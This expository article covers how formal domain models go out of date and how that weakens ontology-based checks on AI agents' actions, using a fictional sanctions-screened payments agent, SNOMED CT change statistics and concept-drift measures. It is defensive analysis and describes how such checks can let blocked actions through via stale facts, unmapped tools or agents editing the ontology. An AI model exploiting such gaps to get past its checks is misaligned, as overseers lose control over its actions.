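# Keeping formal domain models current as the world they describe changes

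## Domain models and the checks they support on an AI agent's actions

A domain model is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. Hospitals use domain models to record diagnoses and drugs in a form that software can search, and companies use them to label the figures in their accounts so that a regulator's computers can read them. A model that mainly lists and arranges categories is usually called a "terminology" in medicine and a "taxonomy" in finance. An ontology is a domain model written in a formal logic, so software can use it to draw conclusions that nobody typed in.

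Developers now also use domain models to control AI agents, meaning language models that can call tools to send an email, change a record or pay a bill. In an action check, the agent proposes an action, and before it is carried out, separate software compares it with rules written in the domain model's terms and allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. This is appealing because the rules stay the same from one run to the next, while a language model's behaviour may not. But the field the rules cover keeps changing as companies change owners, drugs leave the market and regulators redraw their categories. Until someone updates the domain model after each change, the check may allow actions it was written to stop.

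### A payments agent and its model

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and may not pay anyone under sanctions. The model behind that rule can be small. It contains three classes, or categories (party, payment and sanctioned party), and particular things that belong to them, such as the fictional companies Harrow Shipping and Delmar Holdings, an investment firm. Every class and every thing has a code, a fixed identifier that software uses to refer to it. Harrow's code might be P-2207, and it stays the same if the company changes its name or a clerk misspells the name.

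The rule then needs to identify the parties it covers, usually with a value set, which is a list of codes that a rule treats as one group. A compliance officer can write the list by copying the government's sanctions list on a given day, in which case it stays the same until someone edits it. Or software can compute the list at the moment of the check by collecting everything that falls under "sanctioned party" in the model. A computed list saves work because it changes with the model, but an edit in a distant part of the model can then change which payments the rule stops, even if nobody has edited the rule.

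Computing pays off mostly because sanctions can reach companies that no list names, such as subsidiaries. Suppose the model contains this logical statement: if a sanctioned party owns at least half of a company, that company is a sanctioned party too. In symbols,

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{Sanctioned}(x) \land \text{OwnsHalf}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{Sanctioned}(y)\big)$$

where OwnsHalf(x, y) means that x owns at least half of y. If the model also records that Delmar is under sanctions and owns 60% of Harrow, it follows that Harrow is a sanctioned party. That conclusion is an entailment, something that follows logically from an ontology's statements without anyone having entered it. The statement applies to its own results as well. If Harrow owns all of Pell Logistics, then Pell is a sanctioned party, and a person keeping the list by hand would have had to trace both steps.

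The conclusion can still be false. Semantically Speaking's *Structure Is Not Grounding* argues that a reasoner (software that computes entailments) shows what follows from the statements in an ontology but gives no reason to believe the statements themselves. If Delmar sold its stake in March and nobody updated the ownership record, the reasoner will still derive in April that Harrow is a sanctioned party, and the check will stop a legitimate payment. This is a false refusal, in which the check stops an action the rule was meant to allow. If Delmar instead bought its stake in March and nobody updated the record, the result is a missed refusal, in which the check allows a payment the rule was meant to stop.

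### When the model holds no answer

Now suppose the model contains nothing about who owns Harrow. Some software treats an unstated fact as unknown, which is the open-world assumption, so the model entails neither that Harrow is a sanctioned party nor that it isn't. Other software treats an unstated fact as false, which is the closed-world assumption, and concludes that Harrow is not a sanctioned party. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard language for ontologies, uses the open-world assumption, while ordinary database queries mostly use the closed-world assumption.

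The open world sounds like the cautious choice, but it protects nobody on its own. What matters is how it combines with the form of the rule:

| What the model holds about Harrow | Rule: refuse if the payee is shown to be sanctioned | Rule: pay only if the payee is shown not to be sanctioned (open world) | The same rule (closed world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned majority owner | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
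| No owner at all | Pay | Hold | Pay |
| Owners, none of them sanctioned | Pay | Hold, unless the model also states that its lists are complete | Pay |

The cautious combination in the bottom row takes a lot of work, because in an open world software can hardly ever prove that a party is not under sanctions. To make the proof possible, somebody has to close the world by hand in selected places, by adding statements that the sanctions list is complete, that the recorded owners are the only owners, and that Harrow is not a listed party under another name. The statement that the list is complete stops being true the next time a government adds a name.

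Another way to deal with gaps is to require that the data contain certain things. In the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another web standard, a user writes conditions such as "every payee has at least one recorded owner", and software reports every record that fails them as an error. Semantically Speaking says this checking must be kept separate from reasoning in OWL, since data can satisfy every such condition and still misdescribe the world. For example, a record that names Harrow's former owner would pass the ownership check.

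### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent reads an invoice and calls a payment tool with the payee "Harrow Shipping Ltd" and the amount €48,000. The checking software receives a tool name and some text, but the rule it must apply is about payments and parties, so it first has to translate the call into those terms.

One half of the translation concerns the tool. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps every tool call to a class of action, along with the action's effects, the roles of its parameters and the context of the task. A rule about payments then covers any tool that makes payments, whatever its name. The check depends on someone updating the mapping as the tools change. If the company adds a tool that issues refunds and nobody classifies it as "payment", the sanctions rule won't apply to refunds.

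The other half concerns the payee. The software has to match the text on the invoice to the code P-2207, which can be harder than it looks. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe running a screening agent at a Vietnamese commercial bank in shadow mode (alongside the real process, without its decisions taking effect). The agent handled 27 customer-onboarding cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names to plain Latin letters dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The problem was misconfiguration rather than age, but it shows that a check with the right rule and the right list can still fail if it doesn't connect the name to the entry. New aliases and company renamings would presumably cause the same failure in a matching table that was correct when it was built.

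Next, the check retrieves facts: who owns Harrow, whether Delmar is under sanctions, and whether anyone has screened this payee. Facts like these change more often than classes do, and they usually reach the check as copies from another system, so the check relies on those copies being recent enough.

Then the software evaluates the rule. SecureGARD gives a fairly exact picture of how this can go. Its ontology links classes of action to classes of state through four relations: an action may require a state, establish one, invalidate one or observe one. For a proposed action $x_t$ at step $t$, the system works out what is missing,

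$$M_t = \text{Req}(x_t) \setminus \text{State}(A_t)$$

that is, the states the action requires, minus the states the system has verified so far in this task. An action outside the agent's authority gets the verdict "forbidden" whatever else holds. (The ontology starts out with one fixed statement of this kind, which forbids any state-changing action that doesn't trace back to the user's goal or to an approved revision of the plan.) If the action is within bounds and nothing is missing, the verdict is "ready", and if something is missing it is "waiting". Suppose payments require the state "payee screened". The agent proposes to pay Harrow, $M_t$ contains "payee screened", and the payment waits. The agent may then propose to run the screening tool, which goes through the same check. If the screening succeeds, $M_t$ becomes empty and the payment can proceed.

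That calculation combines verified facts about a single task with general statements about what each class of action requires. The facts have little time to go stale because they apply only to that task. The general statements do not change while the system runs, because Xiong and colleagues freeze that part of the ontology before deployment. A running system can therefore record that Harrow has passed screening, but it can't add a new legal requirement for a second screening of shipping companies. The ownership statement has the same weakness. If a regulator lowers the threshold from half to a quarter, the entailments will be wrong even if every fact in the model is up to date.

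Finally, the check allows the action, refuses it, or escalates it to a person. It can escalate a case only if it detects that the case is doubtful. A closed-world check treats missing facts as false, so if the model has no owner on record for Harrow, the check finds nothing doubtful and allows the payment. Escalation therefore also depends on the model, or at least on the model marking where it is incomplete.

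*ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, 2025) applies the same sequence to database queries that a language model writes on the fly, where nobody could list the possible actions in advance. The software parses the query, links each table and column to a model of the database, and labels how the query uses each one. If a query displays names and total salaries for departments numbered above 10, the software labels the names and salaries as data for viewing and the department number as data for filtering, so different rules can govern the two uses. It then marks a reference to a table or column as a violation if a prohibition covers that table or column for the same agent, type of action and use. Administrators can also write permissions, which the system converts into prohibitions before it reasons.

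A design built only on prohibitions depends heavily on an up-to-date model of the database. If someone added a column last week and no prohibition names it yet, a query that uses the column can't violate the rules as written, though another layer might still reject it.

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Bulter and colleagues (2026) apply the constraint earlier, while the agent is composing the action. They compile an ontology's specifications into the tools that the agent must use to create or change records. In the payments case, this might mean a tool that accepts only payees from an approved class. The work is a proof of principle, and the compiled tools can become outdated too, since each presumably reflects the ontology as it stood when the tool was compiled.

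### How closely the model binds the agent

Many systems that advertise an ontology do much less than this. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a six-level scale of how tightly an ontology constrains a language model. The right-hand column applies these levels to the payments agent.

| Level | Name | What the ontology does | The payment to Harrow |
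|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Ungrounded | Nothing | The agent has only its training and its instructions |
| L1 | Context-Injected | Supplies text for the prompt | The agent reads that it may not pay sanctioned parties, and may pay anyway |
| L2 | Discovery-Constrained | Filters the tools the agent can find | An agent outside the finance domain never sees the payment tool |
| L3 | Process-Gated | Enforces approval gates and escalation during the work | The payment waits for a person, because payments are risky |
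| L4 | Output-Validated | Tests what the language model produces | Software tests this payment to this payee against the sanctions rule |
| L5 | Closed-Loop | All of the above, and it also evolves from the agents' experience | The system also proposes changes to the model, for experts to review |

The step from L3 to L4 matters most for action checks. An L3 gate can hold back every payment above a certain risk without containing any information on who is under sanctions, because the person who approves the payment supplies that. Software compares the particular payment with the rule only at L4. An out-of-date sanctions class therefore directly determines which payments go through at L4, whereas at L1 it gives the agent wrong information that the agent may or may not act on.

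Tuan and Sanyal place their platform, which serves 22 industries with more than 650 agents, at L2 to L3. The platform turns the ontology's definitions into text for the prompt, with a default budget of 2,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). When the text is too long, it gives priority to role definitions, then domain definitions, and last to interaction definitions, which include the approval chains and escalation paths. Sensitive operations need a person's authorisation, according to a risk matrix. A "quality judge" scores the agents' output but doesn't test whether it complies with the ontology. The platform also escalates when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but that confidence doesn't measure the age of the domain model.

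For L4, Tuan and Sanyal propose a validator that passes any output whose negation the ontology does not entail. They have not built it, and their 1,800-run experiment measured the quality of written answers rather than the blocking of actions. Developers currently use the ontology to constrain what goes into the language model but don't check what comes out against the same definitions, which Tuan and Sanyal call "asymmetric neurosymbolic coupling." They point out that an agent can receive perfect context and still produce something that violates it. Their account covers only their own platform, so it can't show how common the asymmetry is, though vendors' descriptions of their products suggest that it isn't unusual.

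### What commercial products enforce

The vendors use the word "ontology" more loosely than logicians do. In most of these products it means a catalogue of object types, properties and links, connected to a company's live data. Such a catalogue is a domain model, but software doesn't necessarily draw logical inferences from it.

Palantir, which sells data platforms to governments and companies, documents checks that are actually enforced. According to its *Submission criteria*, an action goes through only if it meets all the conditions that a builder has attached to it. In its example, an airline lets staff change which aircraft flies a given flight. One condition requires the user to belong to the group of flight controllers, and another requires the aircraft's operating status to equal "Yes" at the moment of submission. If either fails, the user gets an error message and nothing changes.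 For the payments agent, the equivalent would be a property on each payee such as "under sanctions: no".

Each condition compares two values. A builder can nest conditions and combine them with "all", "any" or "none", but no step derives Harrow's status from Delmar's, so another process would have to work out the ownership chain and write the result into the property. The system strictly enforces the conditions against whatever value the property holds, so an aircraft that left service this morning will pass if its status is still "Yes".

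Checks on actions are also less useful if edits can bypass them. Palantir recommends a setting that permits edits only through actions. Once enabled, it blocks direct edits and calls from other programs but leaves earlier edits in place. A failed condition also blocks side effects such as notifications. Palantir's *Ontology MCP* describes how outside agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to data and tools. These agents can read objects and run predefined actions within limits that the application sets. The feature was still in beta in April 2026. Having a person review each action first is a separate choice. A reply to AryanThadani02's question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* on the company's forum explains that an agent's action tool can run automatically or fill in the details and wait for the user to confirm.

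Palantir's *Sample architecture* describes two example agents. One creates alerts through the restricted connection. The other uses a connection meant for developers, which lets it update the ontology's types. Such an agent could help keep a model current, but it could also change the terms used to check other agents' actions. A company would want to know which of the two it was doing.

The ontology in Microsoft's Fabric data platform mostly supplies context. Microsoft compares it to a "business context layer" that gives people and agents shared definitions of things like shipments and products, bound to tables of real data. The ontology also contains rules, which start alerts and automated actions when a condition holds, such as inventory dropping below a threshold, according to chafia's post *What's next for Fabric IQ Ontology* on Microsoft's community blog. These rules are triggers rather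 than action checks, which must be able to stop an action. Microsoft also presents the ontology as a way for agents to learn which actions exist and how to invoke them, and promises "safe, auditable actions" because the business rules live in the ontology. None of these descriptions mentions the ontology blocking an action that an agent proposes.

The marketing has kept the same emphasis. When Fabric IQ, the wider product around the ontology, became generally available in September 2026, LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026) reported that it was promoted as a way to give agents company-specific context. A customer, Sonepar, warned in the same article that building the ontologies remains an organisational challenge. In November, Kesselman's *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (2026) described Microsoft IQ as an "enterprise context management platform" that brings business knowledge and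 data together for building agents.

Other products enforce rules, though not always rules that a domain model defines. Tuan and Sanyal describe Microsoft's separate Agent Governance Toolkit as a policy engine that acts at runtime, in under a millisecond, against all ten agent risks on a list from the security foundation OWASP. They don't connect its policies to an ontology. Semantically Speaking reports that the graph database company Neo4j released a feature in 2026 that restricts which kinds of nodes, relationships and properties a database may contain. Because the feature constrains the shape of the data, it could require every payee to have an identifier, but it couldn't stop an agent from paying a particular payee. Amazon's cloud division has published guidance for an architecture with separate components for reasoning, validating constraints and running agents, so whether such a system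 blocks a payment probably depends on what the customer builds.

A product that only supplies context and enforces nothing can still go out of date. According to Microsoft's preview documentation as of March 2026, new rows in an upstream data source don't appear in the ontology until someone refreshes it manually. If a payments agent took its context from such an ontology, a supplier newly added to the sanctions list would look like any other until someone refreshed it.

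## What it means for a domain model to be out of date

Suppose an auditor finds in April that the payments agent's model wrongly lists Delmar as Harrow's majority owner. Delmar may have sold its stake in March, in which case the record was right for years and is now out of date. Or a clerk may have misread a company filing, in which case the record was wrong from the start. Either way, the check stops the same payments, and the company has to remove the same statement from the model. But the cause determines which other records someone should review. After a sale, these are the other records about Delmar, and after a misreading, they are the clerk's other entries.

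### A definition with a date in it

Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, treats an ontology as a document that exists in successive versions, like a conference schedule. Each version asserts a set of propositions, including everything its logical statements entail and everything its human-readable notes claim about the domain. A version is correct if all these propositions hold in every state of affairs that can arise in the domain.

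That suits statements meant to hold always, but nobody expects "Delmar owns 60% of Harrow" to hold in every state of affairs, so a model with such records needs a date. The definition also ignores gaps, since a version that asserts almost nothing is correct. Two additions fix this. Let $s_t$ be everything true in the domain at time $t$, and let $R_t$ be the statements that matter to the model's purpose at that time. The version's errors at time $t$ are then

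$$E_t = (P \setminus s_t)\;\cup\;\big((R_t \cap s_t)\setminus P\big)$$

The first part contains the false statements in the version, and the second contains the relevant truths missing from it. A version is out of date if a change in $s_t$ has added an error to $E_t$. An error present at release means the version was wrong or incomplete from the start. If $E_t$ grew only because $R_t$ did, the version has become incomplete for a new purpose, although nothing it describes has changed.

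A model can be both incomplete and out of date. If a government sanctions another company and the model isn't updated, an open-world model is only missing a relevant fact, while a closed-world model falsely implies that the company is not sanctioned. Both models are out of date because a change in the world caused the error.

A model's comments can also be out of date. Suppose a regulator lowers the ownership threshold from half to a quarter, and an editor corrects the formula but leaves the comment "owners of half or more". Neuhaus calls this a mismatch between the logical theory and the annotations. A reasoner won't detect the mismatch because it doesn't process comments, but an agent given the model as text in its prompt may follow the old threshold.

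An out-of-date domain model is a different problem from what machine learning researchers call "concept drift", which is a change in the statistical relationship between a system's inputs and the right answers. For example, a classifier trained on last year's fraud will start to miss cases if fraudsters change their habits. Either problem can occur without the other. Payments to shipping companies could triple, and every statement in the domain model would still be true. Delmar's sale makes one statement false but doesn't shift any average that a monitor is likely to track.

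### Four causes of change

In 2006 most medical ontologies came out in new releases with little explanation of why anything had changed. Ceusters and Smith (2006), in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies*, mention one scheme that could log 27 kinds of change, such as merging concepts or deleting terms, but had nowhere to record a motive. They separate four causes, which might look like this in the payments model:

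- Reality changed: Delmar sold its stake in Harrow.
- Understanding changed: investigators learn that Delmar has owned another company for years through a front.
- Relevance changed: the company starts issuing refunds, so the model now has to cover customers as well as suppliers.
- Someone fixed an encoding mistake: Harrow had two entries because a clerk had spelled it two ways.

Only the first makes a model out of date in the sense defined above. A discovery adds nothing to $E_t$, because the error was already there before the editors learned of it. *Ontology change* (Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues, 2007) surveys the reasons researchers give for changing an ontology and arrives at much the same list, with a few additions. One addition is that an ontology that builds on another maintained by somebody else may have to change when that one does, even if the world has not changed.

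A change in reality and a change in understanding can call for different edits. Suppose the model holds that Delmar owns exactly one of two small carriers, Orrin and Tane, but doesn't specify which. If an investigator discovers that it is Orrin, then Delmar does not own Tane. If instead Delmar buys Orrin today, it may also own Tane, since Tane may be the one it owned yesterday. In that case, an editor who recorded that Delmar does not own Tane would cause a missed refusal. Logicians who study belief change call the edit after a discovery "revision" and the edit after a change in the world "update". Flouris and colleagues note that most of the philosophical problems in that field also arise for ontologies.

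### Scoring a version against its successor

Ceusters and Smith turn the four causes into a method for scoring successive versions of an ontology. The score for each term, whether present or missing, depends on whether the thing exists, whether it is relevant to the ontology's purpose, what the editors believe about both, and whether the term they typed refers to what they meant. These factors combine into 15 cases, each with zero to five errors. Three cases have no errors: a term that correctly refers to something relevant, the absence of a term for something that doesn't exist, and the absence of a term for something irrelevant.

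Nobody can be certain what exists or what is relevant, so Ceusters and Smith treat each new version as the best view of reality so far and rescore the earlier versions against it. One case they work through in the abstract can be illustrated with an invented company, Brack Marine. In release 1, editors add an entry for Brack Marine but mistype its code, so the entry refers to nothing. In release 2, they correct the code. In release 3, they decide that Brack Marine never existed and delete the entry.

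| Release | Edit | Errors, as judged at release 2 | Errors, as judged at release 3 | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry added with a mistyped code | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Code corrected | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Entry deleted | | 0 | 1 |

At release 2, the editors think they have gained one point. At release 3, they think they have gained three points over release 2 and four over release 1, because they now believe both earlier releases listed a company that didn't exist.

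The last column follows from the fact that, in the original case, the thing existed all along and was merely irrelevant. The editors were right to delete the entry, but for the wrong reason. By the method's counts, the real improvement over the three releases is one point, while the editors believed it was four. Ceusters and Smith acknowledge that the score measures how much editors believe a version has improved. It can help date an error after someone notices it, but not detect the error in the first place.

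The method does at least measure decay. If something disappears and its entry stays, the entry's error count rises from zero to three, although nobody has touched the ontology. If something relevant appears and nobody adds it, the count rises by one. These figures assume a model meant as a snapshot of the present. A model that also keeps history would need a record of the change. For a rule that refuses payments to listed parties, the weights seem to be the wrong way round. A leftover entry at worst blocks a legitimate payment, while a missing entry lets through a payment that should have been refused, which is what the company most wants to avoid. The method counts mistakes about what exists, what is relevant and how to write it down, but doesn't account for the harm they cause.

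An error can also disappear without an edit. If a compliance officer records a company as sanctioned three weeks before the government sanctions it, the entry is wrong for three weeks and then becomes correct. Ceusters and Smith call the equivalent in science a successful prediction.

### Why an ontology is harder to change than a database

Software teams have decades of experience changing database schemas, the definitions of a database's tables and columns. Much of that experience applies to ontologies, but ontologies differ from schemas in ways that affect how a model goes out of date.

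One difference between an ontology and a database schema is that an ontology's statements have logical consequences. Dropping a database column loses data that someone is likely to miss. If an editor removes from an ontology the statement that every shipping company is a company, no record disappears, but a rule about companies may stop applying to Harrow, a shipping company. So an editor has to check both that the old data still fit the new version and that the same conclusions still follow.

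The other difference is that publishers have less control over how an ontology is used. A schema usually serves data that its owner can see, whereas people publish ontologies for strangers to build on. Designers can't know who uses which part of their ontology, as Flouris and colleagues point out, so they can't predict what an edit will do elsewhere. Database researchers traditionally distinguish evolution, which changes a schema while preserving its data, from versioning, which keeps old schemas available. This distinction doesn't hold for ontologies, because other people hold copies and every change adds a version alongside the old ones. A publisher can therefore correct an ontology while a customer's action check keeps using an outdated version.

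### What SNOMED CT's labels record

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology with more than 378,000 concepts (its word for classes), used in over 80 countries. When its editors inactivate (retire) a concept, they usually give a reason. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) tabulate these reasons for the December 2025 international edition in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. The last column here roughly matches the reasons to the four causes.

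| Recorded reason | Concepts | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 38,888 | 27.0% | Mistake fixed |
| Ambiguous | 32,800 | 22.8% | Mistake fixed, or understanding changed |
| Moved elsewhere | 22,433 | 15.6% | Unclear, perhaps relevance |
| Breaks editorial policy | 15,807 | 11.0% | Mistake fixed, or the policy changed |
| Limited | 12,869 | 8.9% | Unclear |
| Outdated | 9,041 | 6.3% | Reality, understanding or relevance changed |
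| Derived from a classification | 9,011 | 6.3% | Unclear, perhaps relevance |
| Erroneous | 2,545 | 1.8% | Mistake fixed |
| Meaning unknown | 415 | 0.3% | Unclear |

The counts add up to 143,809 retired concepts. They must be running totals, since no single release could retire that many. Duplicates and ambiguities make up half of the total, and concepts marked "outdated" make up about 6%. Most of the recorded change looks like editors correcting earlier editors' work.

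But the labels separate the causes only roughly. SNOMED CT defines "outdated" as "no longer current, useful, appropriate or acceptable", which could cover a change in medicine, a change in what users need, or a term that has come to seem offensive. A change in understanding can also be recorded under a different label. Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism*, count it as a scientific achievement to discover that "diabetes" covers more than one disease (diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus). An editor who retired such a concept would probably label it "ambiguous".

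The table also covers only retirements, so it doesn't show how often editors added a concept because a new drug or disease had appeared. Missing additions may be the main way a terminology falls behind. SNOMED CT records no reasons for inactivating relationships, such as the link that places a drug in a drug class. This is unfortunate for action checks, because a value set computed from the model depends on those links. Among inactive concept names with a recorded reason, the reason for about three quarters is only that the concept itself is no longer current.

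Sometimes a concept's meaning changes without the concept being retired. In *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions*, Ceusters and Mullin found that SNOMED CT doesn't always follow its principle that a concept's meaning stays fixed. So 6% is a weak estimate of how much change came from the world, and it could be too high or too low.

Ceusters, Spackman and Smith had examined the terminology's history records nearly two decades earlier in *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* (2007). They found that the records only partially distinguished changes in reality from changes in understanding. One of their recommendations was to record both the period when each component was valid in SNOMED CT and the period when it was valid in reality. Anyone could then tell an entry that had gone out of date from one that had never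 been right.

Audits don't necessarily check whether concepts are current. Lee and colleagues include currency among their eight quality factors, but they left it out when they tried their framework on 58 Canadian concepts for CT scans because the concepts were fairly new. That was reasonable for a small trial, and currency is also checked differently from some other factors. An auditor can find many duplicates by reading the terminology, but has to know what has changed in medicine to find an outdated concept.

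### Whether the method needs its philosophy

Ceusters and Smith call their approach "realist". They hold that the terms in an ontology should stand for things in the world, including general types such as "liver" or "tumour", and that treating terms as standing for experts' concepts causes confusion. Merrill (2010) attacked this position in two papers. Merrill accepts many of Ceusters and Smith's criticisms of older medical terminologies and sees merit in some of their proposals, but argues that neither requires their kind of realism. For instance, an editor can notice that a terminology confuses a disease with its diagnosis without having any opinion on whether types exist.

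Smith and Ceusters reply that their realism is a methodology rather than a doctrine. Someone who thinks only individual things exist can read "type" as shorthand for how scientists use a general term, and still get the full practical benefit. They agree with Merrill that science doesn't need a philosopher's theory to proceed. But they think it does need many separate groups to build ontologies that fit together, and that this can't happen unless the groups accept common constraints. They complain that Merrill's critique never mentions this goal.

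Merrill's second paper replies that the approach suffers from "fundamental incoherencies" and proposes an alternative that would preserve much of what Smith and Ceusters want. Merrill (2011), in *Ontology, Ontologies, and Science*, adds the practical worry that philosophers will go on producing incompatible systems and scientists would have no good way to choose which one to build on. *Realism for scientific ontologies* objects to the requirement that every class have real instances, which is part of Basic Formal Ontology, a general framework that Smith and Ceusters promote. Scientists need to communicate clearly about unobservable things such as elementary particles, even though it can be hard to show whether they exist.

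The reply seems to concede Merrill's narrow point that the method doesn't depend on realism about types. If people who reject types can use the method without loss, it doesn't require types to exist. The scoring needs only the weaker assumption that some facts, such as who owns Harrow, hold whatever the editors believe, and Merrill's objection doesn't challenge that.

Neuhaus offers a theorem as a partial reconciliation. If experts understand a domain correctly, and an ontology correctly specifies their understanding, then the ontology is correct about the domain. As the definitions are written, though, the theorem seems to cover only states of affairs the experts have considered. A model could match its experts' understanding perfectly and still become wrong when the world enters a state none of them had thought about.

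### When the category is made by law

The idea that reality changed is easiest to apply to things that exist regardless of what anyone decides. The category "sanctioned party" is different, because a company belongs to it only if a government has imposed sanctions on it.

Smith and Ceusters distinguish types, such as "electron" or "organism", from collections whose members are alike only in how they relate to something else. Their example of a collection is "organism belonging to the King of Spain", and "sanctioned party" seems to be another. But they show how to define such terms using types. A "thing that has been measured", for example, is the target of a past act of measurement. Similarly, a sanctioned party could be defined as a party that a government has designated in an act still in force, or one that such a party owns to the required degree.

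When a category is defined this way, the reality it describes can change. A new designation, a repeal or a sale of shares is such a change, and so is a lower ownership threshold, whether it is described as a new definition of the category or as a new category with the old name. Legal acts also tend to have dates, so it is often possible to identify the day a model went out of date, which is rarely possible for a model of a disease.

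A new interpretation of a law is harder to classify. Suppose two sanctioned parties each own 30% of Harrow, and the regulator publishes guidance that their stakes should be added together. If the law always meant this, the model was wrong from the start, and last year's payments to Harrow broke the rule. If the guidance created a new rule, the model went out of date on the day of publication, and the earlier payments were allowed. The model contains the same statements in both cases, and a court might have to decide which case applies.

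A court can also annul a designation back to its first day. A model that listed the designated company before the ruling matched the law as it stood at the time, but not the law as the court later declared it. To account for this, a company using such a model would need to record both when a designation applied in law and when its model contained it, much as the 2007 paper recommended for SNOMED CT.

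Companies also create their own categories. If "high-risk supplier" means any supplier on the risk committee's list, the committee can regret a decision but can't be mistaken about who belongs there. The model of such a category goes out of date when the committee changes the list and nobody updates the model.

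## When a category's members change but its name does not

Category drift is a change in what a class covers or means while its name or code stays the same. For example, when a company adds a supplier to its "high-risk supplier" list, every rule that mentions high-risk suppliers then covers one more supplier. Nobody gets an error message, because software looks up the class by its code and the code still works.

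Much of the research on this kind of change starts from Wang, Schlobach and Klein's *Concept drift and how to identify it* (2011). They call the change "concept drift", which is also the name of a different problem in machine learning.

### The parts of a class's meaning

Wang and colleagues divide the meaning of a class into its label, its intension (the definition or properties) and its extension (the set of things that fall under it). Stavropoulos, Kontopoulos and colleagues, in *Cross-domain Semantic Drift Measurement in Ontologies Using the SemaDrift Tool and Metrics*, build a measuring tool on this account. They write the meaning of a class $C$ at time $t$ as

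$$C_t = \langle \text{label}_t(C),\ \text{int}_t(C),\ \text{ext}_t(C) \rangle$$

A category's label, intension (what it means) and extension (its members) can each change. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union. Its label used to be "European Community", its intension changed from an economic union to a political one, and its extension grew from 25 countries to 27 between 2006 and 2007.

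To measure a change in the extension, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of members that two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|\text{ext}_1(C) \cap \text{ext}_2(C)|}{|\text{ext}_1(C) \cup \text{ext}_2(C)|}$$

A score of 1 means that the membership did not change, and 0 means that the two versions have no members in common. For the EU's 2007 enlargement, the score is 25/27, or about 0.93. Comparing only the totals can miss changes. The EU had 27 members in 2010 and has 27 now, although Croatia has joined and the United Kingdom has left.

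### Which old class matches which new one

Before comparing two versions of a model, someone has to decide which class in the new version corresponds to a class in the old one. Wang and colleagues offer two approaches and don't choose between them.

The identity approach assumes that a class persists while its meaning changes, so "EU country" in 1995 is the same class as "EU country" in 2007. A researcher can then measure the class's stability, meaning how closely it resembles its earlier self, and find the periods when it changed most. A researcher can also look for a shift, where the old meaning now fits some other class $D$ better:

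$$J\big(\text{ext}_1(C), \text{ext}_2(D)\big) > J\big(\text{ext}_1(C), \text{ext}_2(C)\big)$$

The EU began with six countries. Wang and colleagues say this original group is now closer to the class "Central European states" than to "EU country". The EU now has 27 members, so the overlap between the original six and the current class is at most 6/27, or 0.22.

The morphing approach assumes that a class exists only at one moment and then gives way to a very similar one. The researcher links each class to its most similar successor, forming a chain. This approach can find a split, where parts of a class's meaning go to different successors. Suppose a company restricts "supplier" to firms with a contract and creates the class "occasional vendor" for the rest, and most of its old suppliers have no contract. The label stays with the new "supplier" class, but most of the members move to "occasional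 vendor". A payment rule about suppliers would then miss most of the companies it used to cover.

Shi, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formalizing Concept Drift and Its Variants*, add a definition of merging, which they say earlier work overlooked. They also use "drifted" and "shifted" differently. A class has drifted if it still exists but most resembles some other class in the later version, and has shifted only if it has disappeared. They tested these definitions on keywords from four volumes of conference proceedings. By their test, "spatial cognition" drifted between 1992 and 2011, but in 2022 the keyword that most resembled the 1992 version was again "spatial cognition". They warn that a result like this can be due to chance.

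According to *OntoDrift* (Capobianco, Cavaliere and Senatore, 2020), the identity approach ignores classes that editors have added or removed, while the morphing approach compares every old class with every new one and performs badly on large ontologies. For a terminology the size of SNOMED CT, which has 378,000 classes, morphing would require about 143 billion comparisons.

An action check uses the identity approach even if its builders haven't thought about it. Its rule identifies a class by code, so in a new version the rule applies to whatever class has that code. The people who assign the codes therefore decide what counts as the same class.

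Wang and colleagues tried their methods on four sets of domain models, including a legal ontology and several biomedical ones. Experts in three of the four fields confirmed that some of the results were useful, but Wang and colleagues say this was not a formal evaluation.

### Whether a change of members is drift at all

Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, object that only a change in a concept's intension (its meaning) is drift. The extension of "pig" (the set of all pigs) changes whenever a pig is born or slaughtered, but the concept of a pig stays the same. A country can get a new government without any change in what "government" means, although a model may well need to record which government is in office. Fokkens and colleagues accept that the EU is a less clear case, because its member states partly define it.

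Fokkens and colleagues also limit how far an intension can change. Experts in the field choose a core, such as "voting power for people" for democracy. The associations around the core can vary, so a 19th-century democracy may restrict voting by gender and income. If the core changes, they say that a different concept has taken over the old name.

The objection seems right about meaning. The class "sanctioned party" gains and loses members all the time, and a new designation doesn't change what the term means. But an action check depends on the term's extension, the set of parties it currently covers. The check compares a payee's code with the codes in a value set, so if the value set contains the wrong codes, the check can give the wrong result even when the definition is correct. The people who maintain the check need to decide whether those who wrote the rule would have wanted it to cover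 the new member.

### How a nasal spray silenced a smoking alert

Hospital software shows doctors alerts, such as a reminder to prescribe a drug, and uses value sets of drugs to determine when many of them appear. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving a drug's route, which is how the patient takes it (for example, as a tablet, an injection or eye drops).

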